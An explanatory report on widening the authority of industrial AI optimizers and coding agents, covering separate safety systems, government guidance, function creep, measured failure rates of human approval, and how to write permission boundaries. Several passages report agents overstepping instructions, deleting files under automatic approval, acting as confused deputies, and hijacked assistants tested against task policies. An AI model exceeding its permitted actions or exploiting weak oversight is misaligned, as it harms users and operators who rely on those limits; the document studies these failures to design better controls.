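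In June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, whose agents recommend actions and take them on the operator's behalf when something abnormal happens. The company demonstrated it at a live petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. Honeywell's chief of process automation said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but the company described the Ruwais installation as a proof of concept in the same announcement.

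In several pilots, the system predicted trouble an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm. This advantage doesn't by itself justify closed-loop control, because ten minutes may be enough for an operator to check the readings and act. If so, the prediction is just as useful when the system only advises. The case for letting the software act is stronger when the warning is short or several problems arise at once.

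The German chemical company Evonik has kept its AI in an advisory role. At its plants in Marl and Antwerp, a system called COMPAS suggests efficient settings on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Engineers trained it on more than a million simulated operating conditions, including ones that had never occurred in the plants. In November 2026, Evonik reported that the first applications had cut steam use per unit of output by about 6%, and it hoped for long-term savings of 9–18%.

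The difference between Evonik's 6% and Yokogawa's 40% is not good evidence that closed-loop control saves far more, because the plants, processes and starting points all differ. Yokkaichi's operators were struggling with two valves that no existing controller could handle, which left a lot of room for improvement. To measure what direct control adds, a plant would have to run the same optimizer both with operators acting on its advice and with it controlling the plant directly, perhaps on alternate days. The trials by Google and Trane didn't measure this, because they compared the AI with a different controller rather than with the same AI giving advice.

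Suppliers are also offering AI to water utilities. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes a product launched in June 2026 that keeps learning and adjusts a water or wastewater plant's performance alongside its existing controls. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations* reports that another supplier, Xylem Vue, favors agents that coordinate work across a utility's systems but leave specified critical decisions for a person to validate. Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook* announces an industry guide, due in January 2027, to where utilities have used agents successfully and where they should avoid them.

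### Why the safety system stays separate

IEC 61511 is an international standard for safety systems in plants that process materials such as chemicals, oil and gas. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assesses major-hazard sites against it or an equivalent standard. In its *Discipline guidance*, HSE also expects a site to show a direct link between each safety system and the hazard it protects against.

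Under the standard, the safety system is normally separate from the control system. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) explains why. A fault in the control system is then less likely to disable the protection too, and an intruder who changes the controls does not automatically gain access to the safety system. Engineers modify the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. Separation also makes the safety system easier to test and reduces the analysis needed to show that it works.

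These reasons apply even more strongly to an optimizer that learns. If a model that retrains daily were part of the safety system, engineers would have to verify the protection again every day. With a separate safety system, they only need to know that the steam will shut off at 95°C, whatever the optimizer has ordered.

Even so, "separate" can mean several things. In the oldest designs, the two systems share no networks, computers or software. In the integrated designs now common, they have separate controllers but share a network, and engineers may program both from the same workstation. A few plants run both on the same controller. The 61508 Association warns that cyber risk rises with integration, and that the same team may build and maintain both systems. An engineer who misunderstands the process can then make the same mistake in both.

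Separate sensors and valves matter as much as separate computers. If the solvent tank's controller and safety system share a thermometer that reads 20 degrees low, the safety system will register 75°C when the solvent is at 95°C and will do nothing. If they share a steam valve and it sticks open, neither system can close it.

Making the safety system independent also doesn't prevent harm below the shutdown point. An optimizer could hold the solvent at 94°C for a month, spoiling the product and wearing out the seals, without triggering the safety system. Protection against this kind of harm depends on the limits the plant gives the optimizer and on operators noticing the problem.

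An optimizer can also make the safety system work more often. Suppose the shutdown fails one time in 100 when the tank needs it. If the temperature reaches 95°C once in 20 years, the plant can expect an unprotected overheating about once in 2,000 years. If an optimizer saves energy by running closer to the limit, and the temperature now reaches 95°C once a year, the plant can expect an unprotected overheating about once in 100 years. That is 20 times as often, even though the safety system is as reliable as before. Before closing the loop, a plant should therefore estimate how often the optimizer will trigger a shutdown, and afterwards count how often it does.

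### What nine agencies advised in December 2025

Governments have begun to give advice on AI in these systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies, from seven countries in all, produced CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes. The agencies give examples of AI uses, both established and potential, for each layer of a plant:

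| Layer | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Supplying data to train models |
| Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| Supervisory control | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| Site-wide systems | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant data |

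Most of these uses involve detection or advice. Language models belong mainly in the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also warn that such information can mislead the people who make those decisions, so limiting a language model to recommendations doesn't remove the danger.

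The agencies advise plants to limit direct control by AI without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. They urge particular caution where AI directly influences control, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. If AI is changing the control logic, the plant should add triggers for a person to step in, such as a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor.

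CISA and its partners hold humans ultimately responsible for physical safety. To meet that responsibility, a plant should keep an inventory of its AI components and everything that relies on them, and log the AI's inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines so investigators can tell who or what made a change. The plant should also define thresholds for safe behavior and decide in advance when to switch back to a system without AI.

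An AI failure should not disrupt critical operations, and operators need to be able to return every process the AI runs to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need to know how to bypass or replace the AI, and the plant's safety and emergency procedures should cover the new ways it can fail, though all of these measures are voluntary.

Current practice follows the agencies' advice on fallbacks more closely than their advice on human involvement. Google and Yokogawa both built in a return to conventional operation years before the agencies recommended one, and Yokogawa's agents at Fadhili work through the plant's existing safety functions. Evonik keeps a person in every decision, but at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, AI controls equipment continuously without anyone approving each move. The agencies ask plants to limit such control but do not forbid it. Control of two valves, with a narrow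 band around a target level, could reasonably count as limited, but it is harder to argue that control of an entire gas-cleaning process does. Outsiders cannot easily judge logging and inventories because most public information about these systems comes from the companies that sell or use them.

The agencies and Honeywell conflict most clearly over skills. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the ability to run equipment by hand, and advise plants to keep training them. Honeywell promotes Experion Cognition as a way to give each operator more responsibilities and to let less experienced staff run a plant as a veteran would. That may work well while the agents are running, but if they fail during an emergency, an operator with more equipment to look after and less practice controlling it will have to take over by hand.

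## Why the next step gets taken, and how much human approval restrains it

In all four sectors some systems gained authority, but the reasons differed. Google's operators wanted the cooling software to act directly because carrying out its recommendations was too much work. Trading firms automated orders because people were too slow, and the Predator already carried the laser designator that a missile needed. A measure that removes one of these pressures may not affect another. The usual restraint is requiring a person to approve each action, and experiments now show fairly well how many errors that person catches.

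### What pushes a system to the next step

The work of approving an agent's actions is best documented for coding agents, programs that write software and run commands on the user's computer, often after asking permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use such agents at work and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Many users respond by switching to automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. The users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Since all 290 reports describe failures, they can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

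Hiring more people can reduce the labor but not always the delay. Ten more reviewers could share a queue of proposals, but none could approve a trade in a thousandth of a second. In military targeting, software has reduced both the labor and the delay. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used Maven to cut targeting time by a factor of 100 with only 20 people, while a comparable targeting cell in the Iraq war had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The corps did this without removing anyone's approval. But when software prepares a target in minutes instead of days, approval makes up more of the remaining delay, so shortening it becomes more tempting.

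A good record also leads people to give a system more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Trust is a plausible explanation, but people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, and some beginners may not have changed the default setting, which required approval.

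Competition's influence is harder to demonstrate, because companies rarely announce that they gave a system more authority to keep up with a rival. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) cites interviews with US public agencies in which pressure from outside organizations was a critical influence on decisions about AI tools. Companies at least have a clear commercial incentive to give systems more authority. Anthropic reports that business customers who let Claude Code act without asking submit about 25% more code changes, although the customers who chose that mode may have been more productive anyway. A supplier that refuses to widen what its system may do can also lose the customer, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon replaced it.

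When the equipment is already in place, even a weak reason can be enough to take the next step, because doing so may require only a changed setting. Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that such changes are normal because algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed. For example, a system that lets employees through a company's doors can later record their attendance or check whether they are wearing masks.

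The right remedy depends on which of these causes is at work. If operators are tired of entering settings, the plant can ask for fewer, larger changes, or let the software enter a setting after a person has chosen it. Neither would help a firm whose competitors trade in microseconds.

### Function creep

In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analyzed it. He defined function creep as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. In his account, it differs from ordinary innovation because people don't sufficiently recognize the change as a transformation, and so don't discuss it.

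Not every expansion is imperceptible. Arming the Predator was an expansion, but lawyers and officials argued about it beforehand. Adding number-plate reading to police drones is a better example of imperceptible expansion, because the drones and their flights stayed the same.

A developer who is tired of permission prompts in Claude Code can write a rule that lets the agent run anything in Python, a common programming language, without asking. Although the rule covers only one tool, it removes most of the protection, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written some rule of this type. Only 5% allowed every command outright, while another 43% had rules like the Python one, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.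 The overall share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic then made a larger change openly. From August 14, 2026, Claude Code stopped asking users by default to approve each action in new sessions on several plans. An AI classifier now checks the actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The company published its reasons and test results a week before the switch, which gave anyone who objected specific claims and evidence to dispute.

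Koops also links function creep to ratchet effects, in which a step is easier to take than to reverse. The distillation column at Yokkaichi is a likely candidate for such an effect, because its only fallback is manual control.

Kornweitz objects that the idea of creep assumes a clear original purpose, when the people with influence over a system decide what counts as its purpose. He also describes harm from a use that never took place. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that their government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to personal data, but suspicion alone put the workers in danger.

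According to Kornweitz, Koops proposes regularly assessing what a system does and, if its use has changed, either arguing why the change fits its purpose or taking measures to make it acceptable. This remedy holds up against the objection about purpose, but someone has to write the purpose down early. Otherwise, the people who later assess the system can say that whatever it now does was always its purpose.

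### Do systems really tend to widen?

Histories of automation are a poor guide to how often a system's role widens, because widening makes news and a program that only gives advice for ten years does not. Even so, the four sectors include several cases in which the role was cut back or did not widen. Axon paused its armed drone, San Francisco reversed its robot policy, Meta narrowed automatic removal, and Evonik's software still only advises.

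Suppose 100 companies install advisory software and ten of them later let it act. If journalists and researchers write about eight of those ten but only four of the other 90, two-thirds of the published cases will be companies that let the software act, even though only one in ten did.

Chappidi and Singh come closest to studying the missing cases. They reviewed the literature on why organizations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them, then collected cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They sorted the reasons into six groups, including ethical concerns, lack of resources, legal worries and changes in an organization's priorities. Many of the cases had little to do with ethics. Earlier work had mostly examined systems already in use. One such study, by Johnson and colleagues, covered 40 public cases of abandonment, mainly over real or potential harm.

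This research shows that many projects stop for reasons that outsiders seldom hear about. It doesn't give a rate, because nobody has a list of all the systems that could have been given more authority. It also covers abandoned projects rather than systems that continued only to make recommendations. To measure how often systems gain authority, researchers would have to take every system on some register at a fixed date, such as every police drone program with a federal waiver, and check five years later what each was allowed to do.

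Anthropic's usage data is the nearest thing to a count of how often the next step gets taken, since it covers a whole product and not only the cases someone chose to report. It shows a real tendency to take that step, but even very experienced users did not give full approval in advance in most sessions. The data describes individuals who could change a setting themselves, so it is weak evidence about a hospital or a water company, where several people must agree. For institutions, the evidence is enough to justify planning for the next step, which is often easy and attractive, but not to show that most systems eventually take it.

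### The cost of approving everything

If operators had still had to approve each of the 288 daily settings proposed by Google's cooling software, at one minute each, the work would have taken 4.8 hours a day, or 1.6 hours per person across three shifts. Because a proposal would have arrived every five minutes, the operator on duty would never have had more than four uninterrupted minutes for other work.

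*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explores what follows if a human reviewer's attention is limited. It compares two filters that decide which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. One refers five actions a day to a reviewer, and the other refers 500. The second has the worse outcome because the reviewer tires and begins to approve without looking. This result comes from a model that assumes fatigue, not from observing reviewers, so it shows how extra oversight could make outcomes worse but not how often it does. It still supports Breeden's doubt that a human could check every action of a financial agent.

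### When the automation fails

Approval is also supposed to keep people ready to take over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested this with 30 people who controlled a simulated process. Endsley and Kaber varied whether the person or the computer monitored the displays, generated options, chose one and carried it out, and they made the automation fail several times.

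People benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions while everything worked, but they recovered worse from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Google's operators wanted to stop entering settings by hand, which involves the same trade-off. Automating only the choice between options reduced workload and improved people's awareness of the situation, but had little effect on their performance.

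The meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. It ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance in normal operation (0.51) and worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34).

The effect was much stronger in experiments where the automation moved from analyzing information to selecting actions. The correlations were 0.68 and −0.90, which suggests that people can lose their readiness as soon as a system starts recommending, before it acts. But the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results predict how professionals perform in complex work. The results are still a good reason for a plant to test its own staff with the automation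 switched off.

### How often people catch a bad proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

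Wrong advice can sway even experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong answer more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

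The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked with an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Operators are therefore also more likely to approve a proposal if they can accept it with one click but must write an explanation to reject it.

The most direct measurement of how well human approval restrains these systems comes from an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands.

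Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were not protecting their own files, so developers at work may do better. But even at three times the testers' 13.6% rate, they would let most of the dangerous commands through. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company conceded that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

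Few people seem to review that carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so they probably review less carefully than these figures suggest.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review them. If 99% of an agent's commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Someone who clicks without reading could have a similar approval rate, which is why the planted command is so useful.

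Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a plant gives a system more authority because it has worked reliably for months, its operators may already have stopped checking it for the same reason.

### When approval improves the outcome

Approval can still stop many unwanted actions when there are few decisions and people understand them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Without approval, all seven would have gone ahead. People who had to approve every action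 blocked 59.6% of them and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones.

Yan expected that people might do better if they set rules in advance, so another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions that the assistant asked them about. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but in total the group blocked only about 40% of unnecessary actions. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully random, but it shows that an "ask" rule does little to decide in advance which actions go ahead.

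People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger. Still, users see a plan once, with its goal described in words, while a command is one of dozens and can be hard to read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution and flagging actions that can't be undone among the methods that go beyond simple approval.

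Leaving one important action to a human can also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots kept control of weapon release. These pilots responded faster in a monitoring task than pilots under full automation, and both groups tracked more accurately than pilots without automation.

Training may help people judge advice more accurately. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public a target identification task. Participants made a judgment, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone than the public to misjudge the advice. They had studied AI and military decision-making, but they had also chosen a military career and passed a selective admissions process, so their training may not explain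 the difference.

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). AI explanations are less dependable. They help when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem, but otherwise they can make people trust wrong advice more. Not every group defers more over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back.

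### How to test an approval step

Because results vary this much, a plant can't assume its own approval step works, but it can test the step by mixing deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones. Suppose software proposes new settings every five minutes and carries them out unless an operator objects within 60 seconds.

1. **Prepare the bad proposals.** Engineers who know the process write 100 proposals that a competent operator should reject, and agree on the reason for each. Some should be obviously wrong. Others should look normal but be wrong under current conditions, such as during a repair.
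2. **Make them harmless.** A block further down the line must stop a planted proposal from reaching the equipment if the operator lets it through. The team tests this block first.
3. **Hide them in ordinary work.** Two a day, at random times on every shift, would take 50 days. Operators should know that tests take place but not when, and the results should not count against them personally.
4. **Record every decision and its time.** This includes the real proposals, because someone who rejects everything would catch all the bad ones. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues, a test must measure whether people catch errors and also whether they leave correct output alone.
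5. **Compare the times with the veto window.** A correct rejection after 75 seconds counts as a miss, because the software has already acted. If the software instead waited for approval, a slow answer would only delay the change.
6. **Look at the worst conditions separately.** An average can hide a night shift that catches half as many as the day shift, or a decline after several hours of work.

The share of dangerous proposals that operators must catch depends on how often the software makes them and how much harm the plant can accept. At 288 proposals a day, the software makes about 105,000 a year. If one in 5,000 is dangerous, operators will face 21 dangerous proposals a year. If they caught 13.6%, the same share as Anthropic's testers, they would let 18 through. If they caught 90%, they would let two through. If the plant can accept no more than one a year, they have to catch at least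 95% in time.

The test also has to be large enough. If operators catch all of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If they catch 98 of 100, it could be about 6%, which is too high here. If they catch all 100, it is unlikely to be above 3%, and the plant can reasonably count approval as a limit, but only for the kinds of error it tested and only while the workload, screen and veto window stay the same. The planted errors may themselves keep operators alert, so the plant should keep inserting a few after the test.

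If operators catch too few bad proposals, the plant should design its other limits as though the software acted alone. It can keep the approval step, since catching even half of the bad proposals helps, or make the operators' task easier and test them again. If the software made small changes on its own within fixed limits and sent an operator only five large ones a day, reviewing them at one minute each would take five minutes a day instead of 4.8 hours.

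## Writing down what a system may do

If operators miss many dangerous proposals, other limits have to stop those proposals, and someone has to write those limits down before they can be applied. Writing limits down is often hard, as the building managers in Google and Trane's trials found.

A hypothetical waterworks adds chlorine to drinking water. Too little leaves germs alive, and too much can irritate the people who drink the water. Every five minutes, software reads the plant's sensors and proposes a pump setting, in milligrams of chlorine per liter of water (mg/L). An operator accepts or rejects the proposal on a screen, and the supervisory control system sends accepted settings to the pump.

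### An inventory of effective authority

Before setting limits, the waterworks needs to know what the software's output already causes. An inventory takes four steps:

1. List every output, including logs, alerts and messages to other programs.
2. Follow each output to the person or program that uses it, and find out what happens next.
3. List every credential and connection the system has, with everything each one makes possible.
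4. Mark whatever is possible but not permitted.

For the dosing software, the result might look like this:

| Output or connection | What it leads to | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed chlorine setting | Operators accept nearly every proposal, and the pump follows | Yes |
| Daily log of settings | The purchasing office uses it to order chlorine | Yes, but nobody had recorded this use |
| "Sensor fault" message | A pumping station stops its pumps when it receives one | No |
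| An engineer's login, for reading the sensors | The login can also change any setpoint in the works | No |

The project's documents would probably mention only the proposed setting. The fault message can cut off a district's water, even though it looks purely informational.

Borrowed logins like the engineer's are a common problem. Reid and colleagues advise organizations to give each agent its own identity, specified permissions and a named owner, and not to let it use a person's credentials. With the engineer's login, the software can do everything the engineer can, and if it changes a setpoint, the plant's records will show the engineer's name.

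An agent can also act through other agents. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out a request from another agent that lacks them. If the dosing software can send work orders to a maintenance agent, and that agent can close valves, the dosing software can in effect close valves too.

Following an output includes finding out what the recipient assumes when information is missing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes on a contractor's request for a flight without specifying the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request were a form with required fields, the booking agent would see the gaps and ask.

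When the inventory shows that a system can do something it isn't permitted to do, removing the ability is usually better than forbidding its use. The waterworks can replace the engineer's login with one that can only read sensors. It can also disconnect the fault message from the pumping station, or keep the connection if it is useful and set limits on it.

### Capability and permission

A system's ability to do something doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil, where they work, plans to rate each AI agent on two separate scales:

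| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when someone calls it | Carry out a single task when someone calls it |
| 2 | Help people make decisions | Advise only |
| 3 | Complete tasks that people define | Act under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
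| 5 | Run a whole operation | Act within set policies, without human intervention |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission level they can consider. An agent at C3 can have at most A3. Reviewers then choose a permission level at which the risk is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the actions and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

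Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company allows to do less than they can. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan a whole repair (C4), but it works under supervision (A3) because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3), but it only advises (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

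At A3, a person must approve an action unless it is reversible or the company can limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a change to stored program code as reversible, but not a control command in a chemical process. By that standard, the dosing software needs approval for each change or some other protection against a wrong dose.

The capability ceiling works less well for simple machines. A thermostat is less capable than any of these agents, but it can run for years without approval because it can only switch one heater on and off. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. In practice, how much freedom is safe depends heavily on how narrow the scope is.

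Permission also depends on the setting. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a machine that can work autonomously in a warehouse. The machine is just as capable in a care home, but the people around it are frailer, so the warehouse permission should not carry over.

A boundary should describe the permission in words, because the same label can mean different things on different scales. On ExxonMobil's scale, A3 means that people supervise the agent's actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses A3 for an agent that acts autonomously within set limits. A supplier and a customer could therefore agree on "A3" and expect different things.

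### The parts of a boundary

The waterworks might begin by allowing settings from 1.2 to 1.8 mg/L and changes of at most 0.05 mg/L at a time. Although both limits look cautious, twelve changes are enough to cross the whole range, so software making one every five minutes could go from the weakest permitted dose to the strongest in an hour.

The waterworks therefore adds a cumulative limit. The changes in any 60 minutes, up or down, may add up to no more than 0.20. The software can still take four full steps in quick succession when the river water changes, but it then has to wait until an hour after the first one. Crossing the whole range now takes at least two hours and 15 minutes.

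The chlorine limit covers any 60 minutes because a limit that reset on the hour would let the software take four steps between 9:40 and 9:55 and four more between 10:00 and 10:15, a change of 0.40 in 35 minutes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking what AI agents do, counts actions in fixed periods that reset in this way. *AESP* (2026), a payment scheme for agents, avoids the problem by using rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. It also counts money that an agent has reserved but not yet spent.

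The full boundary has nine parts:

| Part | Boundary for the dosing software |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Propose a setting for chlorine pump 1, and nothing else |
| Size | 1.2 to 1.8 mg/L, changing by at most 0.05 per step |
| Rate | One proposal every five minutes |
| Cumulative total | At most 0.20 mg/L of change, up or down, in any 60 minutes |
| Place and time | This works only, whenever an operator is on duty |
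| Required conditions | Two chlorine sensors agree within 0.10 mg/L; they read at least 0.5 mg/L and no more than the setting; nobody is repairing the pump |
| Reversibility | Staff can hold back treated water for two hours, while it is in the storage tank |
| Exceptions | The duty supervisor may approve a change over the hourly limit, one at a time; each approval expires after ten minutes |
| At the limit | Outside the range or step size: refuse, and keep the present setting. Over the hourly limit: ask the supervisor. If a condition fails: stop proposing and alert the operator, who sets the dose by hand |

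The entry on reversibility sets no limit itself, but it helps in choosing the other numbers. Staff have two hours in which they can still hold back the water, and the hourly limit keeps the software from changing the dose by more than 0.40 in that time. Without that limit, the software could move the dose across its whole range and back before the first badly treated water left the tank.

Approvals expire because conditions can change while someone is deciding. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. An agent asks a person to approve a transfer of 1 credit. While the person considers it, another agent spends 1. The transfer was within the limit when the agent asked, but making it now would bring the total to 11. The same can happen at the waterworks if an operator changes the dose by hand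 while the supervisor is deciding, so the plant should check the proposal against the boundary again just before acting on it.

Laws can set limits of the same kinds. California's motor vehicle department can restrict the size of a driverless car company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. A cap on fleet size is a cumulative limit, because 1,000 cars can block more streets than ten even if each one obeys the speed limit.

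### The boundary as a rule

Software can apply most of this table if someone writes it as rules. Peng models a policy as a function that takes a request and any relevant facts, such as how much a team has already spent, and returns "allow" or "deny". A request may go to a person for a decision, but it eventually ends in one of those two answers.

The rule for the dosing software has the form

D(state, history, proposal) → allow, refuse or escalate.

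Let c be the present setting, x the proposed one, and H the total of all changes in the past 60 minutes. The rule makes these checks in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. If a required condition fails, refuse.
2. If x < 1.2 or x > 1.8, refuse.
3. If |x − c| > 0.05, refuse.
4. If H + |x − c| > 0.20, escalate to the supervisor.
5. Otherwise, allow.

Suppose the setting is 1.45 and the changes in the past hour total 0.18. A proposal of 1.47 brings the total to exactly 0.20, so the rule allows it. A proposal of 1.48 brings the total to 0.21, so it goes to the supervisor. The rule prohibits 1.52 because the step is too large.

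The order of the checks matters because if the rule checked the hourly total before the range, it might send a proposal of 1.81 to the supervisor, who could approve a dose that the waterworks never meant to allow.

Escalation is best for actions that are sometimes right but that a person should check first. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) suggests escalating payments above a set amount and requiring approval for commands that rewrite the recorded history of a software project. Too many escalations would tire reviewers again, so the waterworks should count them and change the limit or the software if they become routine.

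Boundaries often gain new rules, so it matters how the rules combine. In AESP, an action goes ahead if any one of an agent's policies permits it. This makes it easy to give an agent a separate budget for each supplier, but the loosest policy that applies decides the outcome. Suppose the waterworks adds a storm policy that allows 2.2 mg/L but forgets to restrict it to storms. Under AESP, the software could use 2.2 mg/L on a sunny day. If every policy had to permit the action, the ordinary limit of 1.8 mg/L would prevent this, but it would also block 2.2 mg/L during a storm. The safer solution is to write the storm conditions into the policy and have someone test it on an ordinary day.

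### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A boundary can list what a system may do and block everything else, or list what it may not do and allow everything else. The dosing software's permitted list has one entry, the setting of pump 1. A forbidden list would have to include the other pumps, the filters, the alarms and any other equipment the software might reach. When the waterworks installs a new valve, the permitted list blocks the software from operating it, but a forbidden list would allow this until someone remembered to add the valve.

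A permitted list is therefore the better starting point, and aiAuthZ uses one by default, blocking any tool that its policy does not name. This also blocks useful actions that nobody thought of. That hardly matters for a chlorine pump, whose job rarely changes, but it matters more for a general assistant, whose user may ask for something new every hour. Forbidden lists are still useful for making exceptions to a broad permission. For example, an agent may be allowed to read all of a project's files except the one that contains the passwords.

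A permitted list can also be too loose. In their paper on *Sapien*, a system developed mostly at Google, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to refund the person who sent them money last week. The assistant needs one tool that lists transactions and another that sends money. A list that permits only these two tools would still let it send any amount to anyone. The user's instruction can't supply an exact limit either, because the assistant has to look up the amount and the recipient first.

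Sapien instead has a language model write a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation. For the refund, the assistant must first list the transactions, and can then send money only to someone who paid the user that week, in an amount that appears in the list. The model writes the policy before the assistant reads any emails or web pages, so an attacker cannot influence the policy by hiding instructions in them.

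Tiffany and colleagues tested what an attacker could do after taking complete control of the assistant. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one set of test tasks and 62–85% on another set with longer tasks, where lists of permitted tools ruled out about half as many. Under the policies, the assistant completed nearly as many tasks as it did with no restrictions. The results are good evidence for limits that depend on earlier actions, though the policies did not rule out every attack.

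### Stating the conditions

The most developed method for stating required conditions comes from automated vehicles. The engineering standards body SAE (2021) defines a vehicle's operational design domain as the conditions in which its driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include location, weather, time of day and road features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a system that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

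SAE calls a level of automation paired with a domain a "usage specification." The same car can therefore have one level on a freeway and another in a city.

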